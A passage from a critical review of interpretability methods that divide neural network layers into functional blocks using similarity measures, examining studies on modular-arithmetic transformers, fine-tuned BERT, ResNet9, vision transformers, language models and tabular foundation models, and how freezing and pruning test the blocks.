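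A partition into consecutive layers cannot isolate a function spread over distant layers. For example, layer 3 might write an intermediate result into the running sum, layers 4 to 8 might leave it untouched while they work on something else, and layer 9 might use it. Any block containing layers 3 and 9 would also include the layers between them. High similarity between distant layers would not identify the connection either, because one layer can use another's result without producing a similar representation. Finding the connection requires changing what layer 3 writes and measuring how layer 9's update responds. Kim and Lim measured this kind of dependence between neighbouring layers.

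## A test on a network whose stages are known

Null models and outlier checks can expose a false block, but measuring how often the method finds a true one requires a network whose stages are known in advance. Gao and colleagues built one by training a small transformer to do arithmetic in three steps.

### Three sums in three layers

The task takes two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to 58, and computes

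c₁ = (a + b) mod 59

c₂ = (c₁ + b) mod 31

c = (c₂ + b) mod 17

where "mod" means the remainder after division. If a is 40 and b is 30, then c₁ is 11, c₂ is 10 and c is 6. There are only 59², or 3,481, possible inputs. Gao and colleagues trained on a random 80% of them and kept the rest for validation.

They trained Model L one layer at a time. The first layer, with a temporary linear layer on top, learned to output c₁ and b. They then discarded the linear layer, froze the first layer's weights, and trained the second layer to output c₂ and b from the first layer's representation. Finally, they froze both layers and trained the third to output c. The early layers have to pass on b because every later sum uses it. They trained all three layers of Model E together, end to end, on the same task, so it didn't have to compute c₁ or c₂ along the way. Both models reached 100% accuracy.

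The recording sites, numbered from 0, are 0 to 30 in layer 1, 31 to 61 in layer 2, and 62 to 92 in layer 3. Model L's stages therefore end at sites 30, 61 and 92. Model E has no known stages, so only Model L can be used to test whether a partition is correct.

### Searching for known targets

Gao and colleagues first gave the method the values of each target and measured the GW distance from them to each site in Model L. The closest site to c₁ was the output of layer 1, at 0.02, and the closest to c₂ was the output of layer 2, at 0.03. Both are correct, and picking both by chance out of 93 sites would be very unlikely. For c, nine sites tied at about 0.04. They included the output of layer 3, which is correct, but also the input to layer 2, which the network produces before it has even computed c₂.

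The two correct answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because GW ignores which input has which value. Over all 3,481 inputs, c₁ takes each value from 0 to 58 exactly 59 times, as do a and b. If all three are encoded in the same way, they have the same GW distance to every site, so GW can't distinguish the sum c₁ from a or b. The result for layer 1 means that the inputs form a cloud there shaped roughly like that of a variable with 59 equally common values, which could be c₁, a or b.

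Probing does depend on which input has which value. Gao and colleagues trained linear probes on both models and small nonlinear probes (two-layer neural networks) on Model E only. The table lists how many of the 93 sites allowed perfect prediction and which layer output was among them.

| Model and probe | c₁ | c₂ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, linear | 22 sites (output of layer 1) | 22 sites (output of layer 2) | 2 sites (output of layer 3) |
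| E, linear | None (lowest error 52%) | None (lowest error 93%) | 6 sites (output of layer 3) |
| E, nonlinear | 16 sites (output of layer 1) | 5 sites (output of layer 1) | 10 sites (output of layer 3) |

The linear probes had to succeed at the outputs of Model L's layers, because the training procedure attached a linear layer there for the same purpose. In Model E, they failed for both intermediate sums, c₁ and c₂. The best site for c₁ was in the second layer and the best site for c₂ was in the first, the reverse of the expected order. Gao and colleagues suggest that Model E may not learn any function of c₁ and c₂, but they take the nonlinear probes' success as a sign that the matched sites capture both sums.

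A nonlinear probe may be computing the sum itself. It can do this at any site from which it can recover a and b, since these determine c₁, c₂ and c. The results for Model E fit this explanation, because probes recovered both c₁ and c₂ perfectly from the output of layer 1. Model E might have computed both sums in its first layer, or it might have computed neither and kept a and b. Gao and colleagues point out that the probes did not succeed everywhere, and that their accuracy for c₁ was only 1% at many sites in the third layer. Guessing among 59 values would give 1.7%, so the probes found no usable information about c₁ there. But they would also fail if the third layer had discarded a and b, whether or not the network had ever computed c₁.

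One way to distinguish between the two explanations is to train the same probe at the same site to predict a sum that the network's task does not require, such as (a + 2b) mod 59. If the probe does equally well, its success with c₁ is no evidence that the network computed c₁. Scoring the probe on pairs of numbers outside its training set also matters, because with so few possible inputs, even a small probe could memorise many of the answers.

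### Three groups that are not the three stages

The more important test is the one without a target. Gao and colleagues computed the GW distance between every pair of sites in Model L and saw three groups in the heatmap:

- sites 20 to 44, together with sites 52 to 72
- sites 12 to 19, together with sites 45 to 51
- the initial sites and the last few, which mainly resembled themselves

They note that the number of groups matches the number of functions they had trained. However, the groups' members don't match the stages. The largest group has 46 sites, with 11 in layer 1, 24 in layer 2 and 11 in layer 3. These sites form two runs. The first stage ends near the middle of one run, at site 30, and the second ends near the middle of the other, at site 61.

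A correct grouping need not have an edge exactly after site 30, because site 31 is the input to layer 2 and so is the same vector. A result also remains in the network while the next layer uses it, and linear probes could recover c₁ from layer 1's feed-forward network and from the queries, keys and values of layer 2. Sites 20 to 44 could therefore be interpreted more generously as roughly where Model L holds c₁, and sites 52 to 72 as roughly where it holds c₂. But GW puts both runs of sites in the same group, so it still fails to separate the two functions.

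The groups fit the type of operation better. Gao and colleagues also trained a single-layer model on c = (a + b) mod 59 and identified some of its 31 sites by number. Sites 13 to 16 are the attention scores of the four heads, and sites 17 to 20 are the attention weights. If Model L's sites follow the same order in every layer, adding 31 gives the corresponding sites in layer 2, and adding 62 gives those in layer 3. The remaining positions in this table follow from the order of a transformer's computations.

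| Sites | Probable contents | Group in Model L |
|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | Layer 1: input, queries, keys, values | Initial sites |
| 13–20 | Layer 1: attention scores and weights | 12–19 |
| 21–30 | Layer 1: head outputs to layer output | 20–44 |
| 31–43 | Layer 2: input, queries, keys, values | 20–44 |
| 44–51 | Layer 2: attention scores and weights | 45–51 |
| 52–61 | Layer 2: head outputs to layer output | 52–72 |
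| 62–74 | Layer 3: input, queries, keys, values | 52–72 |
| 75–82 | Layer 3: attention scores and weights | Last sites |
| 83–92 | Layer 3: head outputs to layer output | Last sites |

Every edge that Gao and colleagues report is within two sites of the start or end of a run of attention scores and weights. They describe the edges as approximate, so the match is about as close as one could expect. The second group consists almost entirely of attention scores and weights from the first two layers, and the largest group contains nearly everything between them. Layer 3's scores and weights should also belong to the second group, but Gao and colleagues do not report that they do, so the type of operation can't be the whole explanation.

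The one-layer model supports this reading. It learned only one sum, so it has no boundary between trained functions, yet its heatmap also changes most at the attention scores and weights. Gao and colleagues conclude that attention seems to do the major computation. A modular sum may well have steps, and attention could be one of them. But scores and weights are also a different kind of quantity from the vectors around them. The weights, for example, always lie between 0 and 1. GW is sensitive to scale, so this difference could produce an edge even in a layer that does nothing useful. Rescaling the distances would show how much of the pattern is due to scale.

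Kornblith and colleagues had found a similar effect with other measures. They compared representations taken after the attention and feed-forward operations in ten transformers trained from different initial weights. Attention representations were more similar to each other than to feed-forward ones, and vice versa, which produced a checkerboard pattern of similarity.

GW could also miss Model L's first stage, for the same reason it cannot distinguish a + b from a + 2b modulo 59. If layer 1 replaced a with c₁ on a circle of the same size and left b unchanged, the GW distance across the whole stage would be 0. Linear CKA would be 0.5, because b is the same and c₁ is unrelated to a.

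Gao and colleagues also tried other measures on Model L. The version of GW with a fixed matching picked out the last few sites in each layer, while RSA and CKA showed divisions both within attention and between layers. These patterns are closer to the trained stages, but the evidence is inconclusive because each stage is exactly one layer, so any pattern that repeats with the architecture will line up with the stages. Comparing Model L with an untrained copy would show how much of the pattern comes from the architecture.

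In Model E, all sites from 64 onwards had similar representations. Gao and colleagues suggest that the earlier layers may have learned most of the task and left little for the third. The probe results make this doubtful. This block of similar sites contains 29 sites, but even nonlinear probes predicted the answer, c, perfectly at no more than 10 sites in the whole network. At least 19 sites in the block therefore did not allow perfect prediction, although even a linear probe predicted c perfectly at the last site. Some of the 19 are parts of single heads, which may hold only a fraction of the answer, but they are still similar to the final output as measured by GW. The network seems to finish its main task inside this block, even though GW differences there are small.

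### What a stronger test needs

Comparing only sites of the same type prevents the type of operation from dominating the matrix. So does averaging over types, as in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, which averages the CKA of all pairs of sites for each pair of layers. Either way, Model L is reduced to a matrix of three layers. Each layer is its own stage, so no two layers should be grouped together. Such a network can't test whether a method does what it is meant to do, which is to group the layers of one stage.

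The simplest improvement would be to keep the layer-wise training but give each stage several layers. One could train layers 1 and 2 together to output c₁ and b, then layers 3 to 7 to output c₂ and b, and finally layers 8 to 12 to output c. The lengths of the stages should vary between networks, so that an algorithm can't succeed by always dividing the layers evenly. Some networks should have only one stage, to penalise methods that always report boundaries.

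The person who places the boundaries should not know the true ones, and should choose the measure, the algorithm and the rule for the number of blocks before seeing them. With 12 layers and two boundaries there are 55 possible partitions, so a random guess is right less than 2% of the time. If a boundary counts as correct when it is within one layer of the true one, a random guess at a single boundary in the middle of the network will pass 27% of the time. Researchers should therefore compare the score with chance under the same scoring rule.

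Testing a method on a single network can't measure its error rate. If the method found both boundaries in 24 out of 30 networks, its success rate on networks of that kind would probably be between 61% and 92%. If it reported no boundaries in any of 30 networks without stages, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 10%.

Large collections of transformers with known structure already exist. Many start from Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The compiled network follows the program by construction, but Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of its weights and activations are zero, unlike those of a trained network. They therefore used the compiled transformers as templates for training more realistic ones. During training, they ran a network on one input while replacing a component's activations with those from another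 input. The output had to change as it would in the program if the component corresponded to a program step, and stay the same if it corresponded to none.

InterpBench contains 86 such transformers. In 85 of them, each layer of the compiled network corresponds to the same layer of the trained one. The other has six layers and performs a simplified version of a known language task, in which the network reads that John and Mary went to a store and John gave someone a drink, and has to supply "Mary". Each step of that algorithm takes up a whole layer. Gupta and colleagues used the collection to score circuit discovery methods, which are methods for finding the individual heads and feed-forward networks that matter to a task. They could distinguish two methods that earlier work had not clearly separated.

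Later work has used these networks for related purposes. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) annotates 163 components in 84 circuits to test whether language models can explain what each component does. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) comes closer to a test of layer similarity. Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, four by sorting and two by counting, and trained 100 variants of each with InterpBench's technique. They then used the similarity of the networks' representations to measure how hard it was to tell two programs' networks apart, on a scale from 0 (easy) to 1 (impossible). The average was 0.43 among the sorting programs but 0.01 between sorting and counting. Representations can therefore carry information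 about which algorithm a network uses, at least on average over many variants. However, Sun and Toneva compare whole networks and do not divide them into stages.

Benchmarks for similarity measures also don't test whether the measures find boundaries between stages. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) evaluated 24 measures with six tests, only one of which compares layers within a network. That test checks whether similarity falls as layers get further apart, so a measure can pass on a network that changes steadily from layer to layer and has no stages. *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) tests three measures on simulated dynamics built from known parts, but it covers recurrent networks, which process a sequence over time.

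InterpBench's training technique could produce the networks needed for a boundary test. It allows one step of a program to correspond to a set of components, which could include every head and feed-forward network in several consecutive layers. The whole network would be trained at once, which is closer to ordinary training than the way Model L was trained. Building enough of these networks could take considerable work. Gupta and colleagues usually needed between one and eight hours on one graphics processor for each network. When *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried to add 30 more programs, one did not compile in time and 21 of the trained transformers failed to reproduce their program on new inputs, which left eight.

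## Blocks reported in language, vision and tabular models

Nobody knows the true stages of an ordinary trained network, so its reported blocks cannot be checked against them. Readers can still check whether the boundaries fall in the same places across different measures, inputs and training runs, and whether the researchers examined a comparison case that should have no blocks.

### BERT fine-tuned on reviews

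Gao and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of 12-layer BERT, which had been pretrained on general text, to label text as positive or negative. The copy trained on Yelp reviews reached 97.9% accuracy, and the copy trained on SST2, a smaller collection of sentences, reached 92.4%. The researchers then computed the GW distance between the outputs of every pair of layers.

On Yelp, Gao and colleagues saw two or three blocks. Layer 9 was the first to differ clearly from the layers before it, and layers 10 to 12 seemed to form a separate block. Spectral clustering grouped layer 9 with the last three, dividing the model into layers 1–8 and 9–12. On SST2, the first large change came at layers 10 and 11, and layer 12 was distinct. They report no clustering for SST2, but they later treat its last two layers as the distinct group, which implies a boundary after layer 10.

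The main boundary therefore moved by two layers between tasks, although both copies began with the same weights, so it can't be a fixed property of BERT. It may depend on the fine-tuned weights, the texts used to compute the matrix, or both. Running the Yelp model on SST2 sentences would help separate these explanations, because it would change the texts but keep the weights.

The choice of measure matters less on Yelp than on SST2. On Yelp, CKA gave blocks similar to those from GW but with more variation inside them, and Euclidean distance gave fainter ones. On SST2, RSA and CKA also showed blocks, but the second block was larger, so the boundary presumably falls earlier than with GW. Phang and colleagues had already reported clusters of similar layers in fine-tuned transformers in 2021, using CKA.

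The late block may just be the layers in which the reviews have split into a positive and a negative group. After such a split, reviews with the same label are close together and far from those with the other label, so all these layers would have similar distance tables. Computing the matrix from positive reviews alone would test this. If the boundary at layer 9 disappeared, the original boundary would reflect little more than the separation of the two classes.

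Before fine-tuning, the GW matrix for BERT on Yelp reviews showed no major differences between layers. Gao and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the pretrained model classified only 49.3% of the reviews correctly, which is no better than guessing. But a model never trained on the two labels would score at chance whatever its layers contained. Earlier probing studies of BERT, described in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026), found syntactic structure in the early layers and meaning in the later ones. If those studies are right, the early and late layers of pretrained BERT already do different things, and the GW matrix doesn't show it.

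The blocks appeared gradually during fine-tuning on Yelp. By iteration 300, layer 12 had begun to differ from the rest. Layers 9, 10 and 11 became distinct later, in the heatmaps for iterations 3,000 and 15,000. The average distance between layers rose slowly at first, then quickly as accuracy improved. Gao and colleagues compare this to grokking, in which a network's accuracy on new data jumps long after it has mastered its training data. The comparison is doubtful because they fine-tuned BERT with a single pass through the reviews, so it had no fixed set of examples to master before the jump. Part of the rise in distance could also come from activations spreading out, since GW depends on scale.

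Pruned versions of the model suggest that strong blocks aren't necessary for the task. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned three more copies on Yelp while removing 25%, 70% or 95% of the weights. The layers differed less in the sparser models, and least in the sparsest, although a similar pattern remained. The sparsest model still classified 96.2% of reviews correctly, 1.7 percentage points less than the full model. Although the distance between layers rose with accuracy during training, a network can evidently reach high accuracy with much smaller distances.

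To test whether the blocks depend on chance, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on Yelp with three random seeds, for 27,000 iterations each. The representations varied, but the general block structure stayed the same. This is useful evidence, but they compared the three heatmaps by eye and don't report whether spectral clustering would put the boundary after layer 8 every time. The runs also probably shared the same pretrained weights. If so, the seed changed little more than the new classifier's starting weights and the order of the reviews, and the result shows that fine-tuning is repeatable, but not that a BERT pretrained again from scratch would have the same blocks.

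### A small image network

Gao and colleagues also trained ResNet9 on CIFAR-10, reaching 91.6% accuracy, and compared 27 recording sites inside it. They report that the GW matrix shows a clear division into three or four sub-networks. The number is uncertain because they read the heatmap by eye. They do not list which sites belong to which group, but they single out three changes between adjacent sites, which would give four groups.

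CKA, RSA and the version of GW with a fixed matching did not support this division. All three showed gradual change through the network. Gao and colleagues call these results not very informative and prefer GW because its groups are clearer. But gradual change may mean that the network has no distinct stages. These three measures all match each image with itself, and GW does not, so their agreement is a reason to doubt the groups. A researcher who prefers whichever measure shows the clearest blocks is also likely to find blocks in any network.

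The randomly initialised ResNet9 had no clear groups, so the architecture alone probably didn't produce the GW pattern. This network is a better control than pretrained BERT, which had already learned a great deal. The result doesn't settle the disagreement between the measures, because training changes a network whether or not it produces stages.

### Vision transformers

Jacobs and colleagues found blocks in vision transformers of different sizes and training objectives. For DINOv2-B, their max-cut method with two blocks separates layers 1–7 from layers 8–12. With three blocks, it apparently keeps layers 1–7 together and splits the rest into 8–10 and 11–12.

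The cut after layer 7 is more convincing than the one after layer 10, because a steady drift would not produce it. The cut after layer 10 is easier to explain without a separate stage. If similarity fell evenly through layers 8 to 12 and each block had to contain at least two layers, the max-cut would score cuts after layers 9 and 10 equally and could return either. The researchers also chose the number of blocks, so the move from two to three is not evidence of a third stage.

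Jacobs and colleagues also investigated what makes the layers of a vision transformer similar. They trained models from random weights on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using stochastic depth, which skips each layer with probability p during training. Higher values of p made the layers more similar to one another. A likely reason is that each layer has to work even when the one before it is skipped, so neighbouring layers learn to accept similar inputs. Training behaved abnormally at p = 0.7 and above, and they left these models out of their further analysis.

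Training with stochastic depth can thus enlarge or brighten the squares in a heatmap without necessarily making their boundaries clearer. If similarity between blocks rises as much as similarity within them, the contrast disappears, but the max-cut still returns the requested number of blocks. Before comparing two models' blocks, it helps to check whether the models were trained with the same amount of stochastic depth.

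### Three phases in language models

Lad and colleagues (2024) proposed four stages in large language models after deleting layers and swapping neighbouring ones, rather than from similarity matrices. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) summarises the stages: early layers assemble tokens into meaningful units, middle layers refine features of the task and of the things mentioned, later layers combine predictions, and the last layers sharpen the output. It also describes a study by Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2025), who compared layers by cosine similarity and found that the middle layers share a representation space, while the early and late layers are more specialised.

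Three later papers each divide language models into three phases, but they measure different things.

*CAST* analyses GPT-2, RoBERTa, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion, using 2,000 sequences from Wikipedia. It presents the CKA matrix as a way to identify three phases automatically, but it describes no algorithm for placing the boundaries, gives no layer numbers for the blocks and includes no untrained model. According to a caption, CKA between neighbouring layers peaks at the phase boundaries. If the plotted value is similarity, the layers on either side of a boundary would be unusually alike, when they should be unusually different.

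The only layer-by-layer numbers in *CAST* come from a separate analysis. It fits a linear map from each layer's activations to the next layer's and estimates the map's effective rank, roughly the number of directions that the map uses. These are the values for GPT-2, whose layers *CAST* numbers from 0:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
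| Effective rank | 683 | 740 | 728 | 323 | 357 | 384 | 419 | 468 | 540 | 628 | 711 | 756 |

The rank drops sharply once, at the fourth layer, and then climbs without a break. This supports one boundary, but a third phase could start almost anywhere along the climb. *CAST* also labels layers with roles such as syntax analysis, but takes these roles from earlier research.

The compression in the middle layers depends on the model and the method. RoBERTa, which reads text in both directions, kept a high rank throughout. When *CAST* replaced the linear map with one between nonlinear features of the activations, the ranks stayed high in all four models. The size of GPT-2's drop also depends on the threshold a direction's contribution must reach to be counted. Changing this threshold moved the estimated rank of the fourth layer between 64 and 507.

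Pandey and colleagues studied GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5, in sizes up to 1.5 billion parameters. They ran 150 short prompts through each model, usually averaged the token vectors at every layer, and computed the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers. They describe three phases, which they call encoding, elaboration and output preparation. In GPT-2, similarity was 0.35 to 0.55 in the first phase, 0.70 to 0.85 in the second and 0.60 to 0.70 in the third.

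They define these phases by fixed fractions of depth. For a model with L layers, the first boundary is at L/4 and the second at 3L/4, each rounded down:

| Model | Layers | First boundary after layer | Second boundary after layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| TinyLlama | 22 | 5 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5 | 28 | 7 | 21 |

Pandey and colleagues describe the boundaries as consistent across architectures, but boundaries set at fixed fractions of a model's depth would be consistent in any set of models. The averages within each phase show that GPT-2's representation changes fastest near the input, but they can't show that the change slows abruptly after layer 3.

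The analysis also doesn't show that the middle phase is a block, because it compares only neighbouring layers. Suppose each neighbouring pair from layer 4 to layer 9 has a similarity of 0.8 and each update is perpendicular to everything before it. The similarity between layers 4 and 9 is then the product of the five neighbouring similarities, 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. In a full similarity matrix, this phase would look like a fairly rapid drift.

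Pandey and colleagues included an untrained model, in which neighbouring layers had similarities above 0.92 at every depth. If that result holds, the lower values in the trained models come from training. But the exact numbers need independent confirmation, because the caption for another result in the paper refers to "mock data". The first token's massive activations can dominate a short prompt, so they may also have affected the averages.

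In the third paper, *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) compare two inputs at the same layer instead of two layers on the same input. They gave Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B reasoning and mathematics questions in English, Chinese, French, Spanish and Hindi, and recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt. At each layer, they measured how similar the activations were for the same question in two languages and for different questions in one language.

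Translations of a question became more similar in the early layers, stayed similar through the middle and diverged near the end. Different questions in the same language showed the opposite pattern, becoming less similar and then more similar again. Shao and colleagues conclude that the first layers turn language into concepts, the middle layers reason, and the last layers turn the result back into text.

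This is the best evidence of the three for a change in what the layers represent, because each comparison holds either the question or the language constant. It is consistent with a middle stage that depends more on content than on language. The middle layers could represent the meaning of a question without working out the answer, so the evidence does not show that they reason. Similarity between translations could also rise and fall gradually, in which case no single layer would mark the start of a stage. Shao and colleagues say that their fine-tuning framework locates the boundaries automatically and then trains only the layers that limit performance on a task.

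They further divide the middle stage into active and idle layers. A layer is idle if its output has a cosine similarity above about 0.95 with the previous layer's output, as layers 23 to 28 do in one set of results. But a layer could pass this threshold because its update is small compared with the running sum, and the model's output could still depend on that update.

The three reports of three phases do not necessarily confirm one another, because almost any quantity plotted against depth is likely to behave differently at the two ends of a language model and in the middle. The first layers have to process token embeddings, and the last have to produce a prediction over the vocabulary. Agreement on the number three would be stronger evidence if the studies also agreed on the layers, but *CAST* does not number the layers in its phases, and Pandey and colleagues did not estimate theirs from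 the data. The largest model in these papers has 8 billion parameters, so they do not show whether much larger models have the same pattern.

### Tabular models: blocks and gradual refinement

A tabular foundation model is a transformer that takes a table with some labelled rows and predicts the labels of the others without changing its weights. Developers usually pretrain them on synthetic tables. Rezaei Balef and colleagues examined six of these models on 49 binary classification tasks. The tables came from two benchmarks, one with up to 10,000 rows per table and one with up to 500.

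For every pair of layers, they computed linear CKA and the average absolute cosine similarity. Four models had clearly visible blocks:

| Model | Transformer layers compared | Parameters (millions) | Separate vector for each feature | Visible blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 12 | 25.8 | No | No |
| TabICL | 12 | 27.1 | No | No |
| TabPFN v2 | 12 | 7.2 | Yes | Yes |
| TabPFN 2.5 | 24 | 10.7 | Yes | Yes |
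| LimiX-2M | 12 | 2.4 | Yes | Yes |
| LimiX-16M | 12 | 16.5 | Yes | Yes |

The two largest models by number of parameters have no visible blocks and the smallest does, which contradicts Rezaei Balef and colleagues' claim that the blocks emerge in the largest models. The presence of blocks matches architecture better than size. TabPFN v1 and the prediction layers of TabICL represent each row with a single vector, while the other four models keep separate vectors for a row's features and let them exchange information. With only six models, this could be a coincidence, but it is a reason to compare each model with an untrained copy before attributing its blocks to learned stages.

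Cosine similarity was sometimes high where CKA was low. Rezaei Balef and colleagues suggest that some attention heads stretch certain dimensions, which would affect CKA more than cosine similarity. A simpler possibility is that the layers share a constant offset, which would raise cosine similarity because the formula they give doesn't centre the activations. Recomputing the cosine after centring would show which explanation is right.

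The paper uses the ordinary formula for CKA, which overstates similarity when there are few inputs, and the smallest table has only 32 rows. This bias probably doesn't explain the blocks, because the patterns were largely the same on the benchmark with larger tables.

Five further experiments tested how predictions develop through the layers:

- **Separation of classes.** The distance between rows of different classes, compared with the distance between rows of the same class, generally grew with depth. In TabPFN v2, it jumped at layer 5.
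- **Probes.** A probe trained on one layer worked better on later layers than on earlier ones. Later layers therefore seem to keep what was there before and add to it.
- **Early predictions.** Each model has a decoder, which turns the last layer's output into a prediction. Rezaei Balef and colleagues trained a separate decoder for every layer. These predicted well from early layers on, while the original decoder needed later ones.
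- **Changing the layers.** Skipping an early layer usually did the most damage, and skipping a middle or late layer often did very little. Swapping layers generally reduced performance. Repeating certain layers slightly improved TabPFN v1 and LimiX-16M.
- **Recovery.** After the removal of a middle or late layer, performance often dropped at the next layer and then recovered. The models generally didn't recover from losing the first layer.

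Rezaei Balef and colleagues propose four stages based on the decoders' performance. The first maps the input into a form that later layers can use, the second builds features and labels, the third aligns the representation with the original decoder, and the fourth calibrates the prediction. They observed the third stage clearly only in TabPFN v2 and TabPFN 2.5, and they say the stages can overlap.

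They nevertheless think that these models refine their predictions gradually. This is compatible with block structure because each layer within a block makes a small update that improves the prediction, so neighbouring layers remain similar, while the representation changes more between blocks. The recovery experiments support the idea that layers share work, since later layers can often compensate for a missing one, although the first layer seems to do something that the others can't.

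This account is plausible, but Rezaei Balef and colleagues don't test whether the blocks are the stages. They derive the stages from the decoders and don't give layer numbers for the blocks. A direct test would first place boundaries in the similarity matrix, then check whether decoder performance jumps at those boundaries. If performance jumped in the middle of a block, the matrix would not show an important change.

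Their last experiment tested whether the layers need to be different. They trained three small models with a design close to TabPFN v2: one with six layers, one with a single layer, and one that applied a single layer up to six times. The repeated layer performed almost as well as six separate ones, with about 20% of the parameters, while using the single layer only once was clearly worse. This fits gradual refinement well, because the small model needed repeated computation but didn't need six different layers. It is weaker evidence about the blocks in the six existing models, because a network trained to reuse a layer may work differently from one whose layers were free to differ.

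### Where the reports agree

The table below lists the number and positions of the reported blocks, how the researchers placed the boundaries, and what they compared the result with.

| Study and model | Measure | Blocks and boundaries | Method for boundaries | Comparison case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, BERT on Yelp | GW | 2 blocks, after layer 8 | Spectral clustering | Pretrained BERT |
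| Gao and colleagues, BERT on SST2 | GW | 2 or 3 blocks, main change at layers 10–11 | By eye | Pretrained BERT |
| Gao and colleagues, ResNet9 | GW | 3 or 4 blocks | By eye | Untrained network |
| Jacobs and colleagues, DINOv2-B | Cosine, same token | 2 blocks, after layer 7; with 3, apparently also after layer 10 | Max-cut, number of blocks set in advance | Random partitions, in another vision transformer |
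| *CAST*, language models | CKA | 3 blocks, no layer numbers | No algorithm described | None |
| Pandey and colleagues, language models | Cosine, neighbouring layers | 3 phases, at 1/4 and 3/4 of depth | Fixed fractions | Untrained model |
| Shao and colleagues, language models | Cosine, different inputs at one layer | 3 stages | Automatic, by their description | Unrelated questions |
| Rezaei Balef and colleagues, tabular models | CKA and cosine | Visible blocks in 4 of 6 models | By eye | None for the matrices |

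The reports agree most clearly on a boundary in the second half of the network. It falls 67% of the way through BERT on Yelp, about 83% on SST2 and 58% in DINOv2-B. Only the reports on language models regularly place another boundary near the input. That difference may be real or may come from the methods. DINOv2-B was partitioned into two blocks, so the partition couldn't have contained both an early and a late boundary.

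The matrices in *CAST* and the tabular study have no null model. Pretrained BERT, the comparison case for both Yelp and SST2, is only a partial substitute because it may already have stages. The untrained networks used for ResNet9 and for the three models of Pandey and colleagues help rule out the architecture as the cause of the blocks, but they cannot distinguish blocks from an uneven drift learned in training. The random partitions used for vision transformers test where the boundaries are, but not whether the network has any. Comparing each matrix with a version averaged along its diagonals would add the missing test against a steady drift, without rerunning any of the networks.

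## Testing whether a block works as a functional unit

The layers in a block that stands out from its null model have similar representations, but they may not work as a unit. To test whether they do, researchers change the network and measure the effect on its output. Depending on the change, the result can show that a simpler module can replace the block or that its layers are interchangeable. It can also show that the block does something no other part of the network does, which is the only one of these results that makes it a functional unit.

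### A small change can matter a great deal

A layer can barely change its input and still be essential. Suppose a token's vector is (1, 0) before some layer. The layer reads from another token whether a review is positive, and adds (0, 0.01) if it is and (0, −0.01) if it isn't. The cosine similarity between the layer's input and output is 0.99995. The next layer multiplies the second number by 100 and adds the result back to it, and later layers use that number to classify the review. Without the first layer, the second number is zero for every review, so the network can't distinguish positive reviews from negative ones.

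Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*. For any set of distinct inputs with labels, there is a transformer that labels every input correctly but gets every one wrong after the removal of the layer that changes its input least. That layer's change can be arbitrarily small. The proof relies on later layers that amplify the small change, and on other layers that make large changes in directions irrelevant to the answer.

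The proof shows only that such networks can exist, so Hinostroza and colleagues also removed layers one at a time from three trained language models. Layer 16 of OLMo changes its input very little, but removing it reduced accuracy by 66% on average across ten datasets, and to chance level on a set of multiple-choice science questions. In a similarity matrix, layer 16 would closely resemble its neighbour, so a partition algorithm would have no basis for singling it out.

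Across all layers and datasets, the correlation between cosine similarity and the change in accuracy after removal was −0.46 for Pythia, −0.23 for Mistral and −0.15 for OLMo. These values probably understate the relationship a little, because Hinostroza and colleagues left out the first two and last two layers, which are easy to identify as important. They also ranked the remaining 28 layers by both quantities and found that the ranks differed in 93.8% of cases, only slightly below the 96.4% expected from two random rankings.

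Conversely, the similarity matrix can show a boundary that makes no difference to the network's behaviour. This can happen when two layers do the same thing, except that one also rotates its output, and the next layer's weights undo the rotation.

### Freezing and pruning BERT

Gao and colleagues tested the blocks they had found in BERT by freezing its early layers. A frozen layer still processes every input but keeps its pretrained weights during fine-tuning. If the important changes for classifying Yelp reviews happen in layers 9 to 12, fine-tuning those four layers should work nearly as well as fine-tuning all twelve. Gao and colleagues trained a new classification layer in every case.

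| Layers fine-tuned | Accuracy (%) | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All | 97.87 | |
| 8–12 | 97.47 | −0.40 |
| 9–12 | 97.43 | −0.04 |
| 10–12 | 97.19 | −0.24 |
| 11–12 | 96.7 | −0.49 |
| 12 only | 93.11 | −3.59 |

Gao and colleagues take the later layers to be crucial because freezing layer 9 lowers accuracy about six times as much as freezing layer 8. But accuracy keeps falling with each further layer, and by far the largest drop comes from freezing layer 11, in the middle of the reported block. Someone who saw only these accuracies would put a boundary after layer 10 or 11, if anywhere. The differences around layer 9 are also so small that repeated runs would be needed to confirm them, and Gao and colleagues give only one accuracy for each setting.

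When only layers 11 and 12 are fine-tuned, layers 1 to 10 remain identical to those of pretrained BERT, where the GW matrix showed no major differences between layers. Layers 9 and 10 therefore can't have separated from the earlier layers as they did in the fully fine-tuned model. Accuracy is still only 1.2 percentage points lower, so most of the model's performance doesn't depend on the four-layer block.

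Gao and colleagues tested pruning by keeping only the first few layers of pretrained BERT and putting a classifier on top. In the similarity matrix, the last four layers had appeared distinct on Yelp and the last two on SST2, so the team tested whether the first four layers would be enough for Yelp and the first two for SST2.

| Layers kept | Yelp accuracy (%) | SST2 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 97.87 | 92.40 |
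| First 8 | Not reported | 90.25 |
| First 4 | 97.86 | 90.25 |
| First 2 | Not reported | 91.86 |
| First 1 | Not reported | 83.26 |
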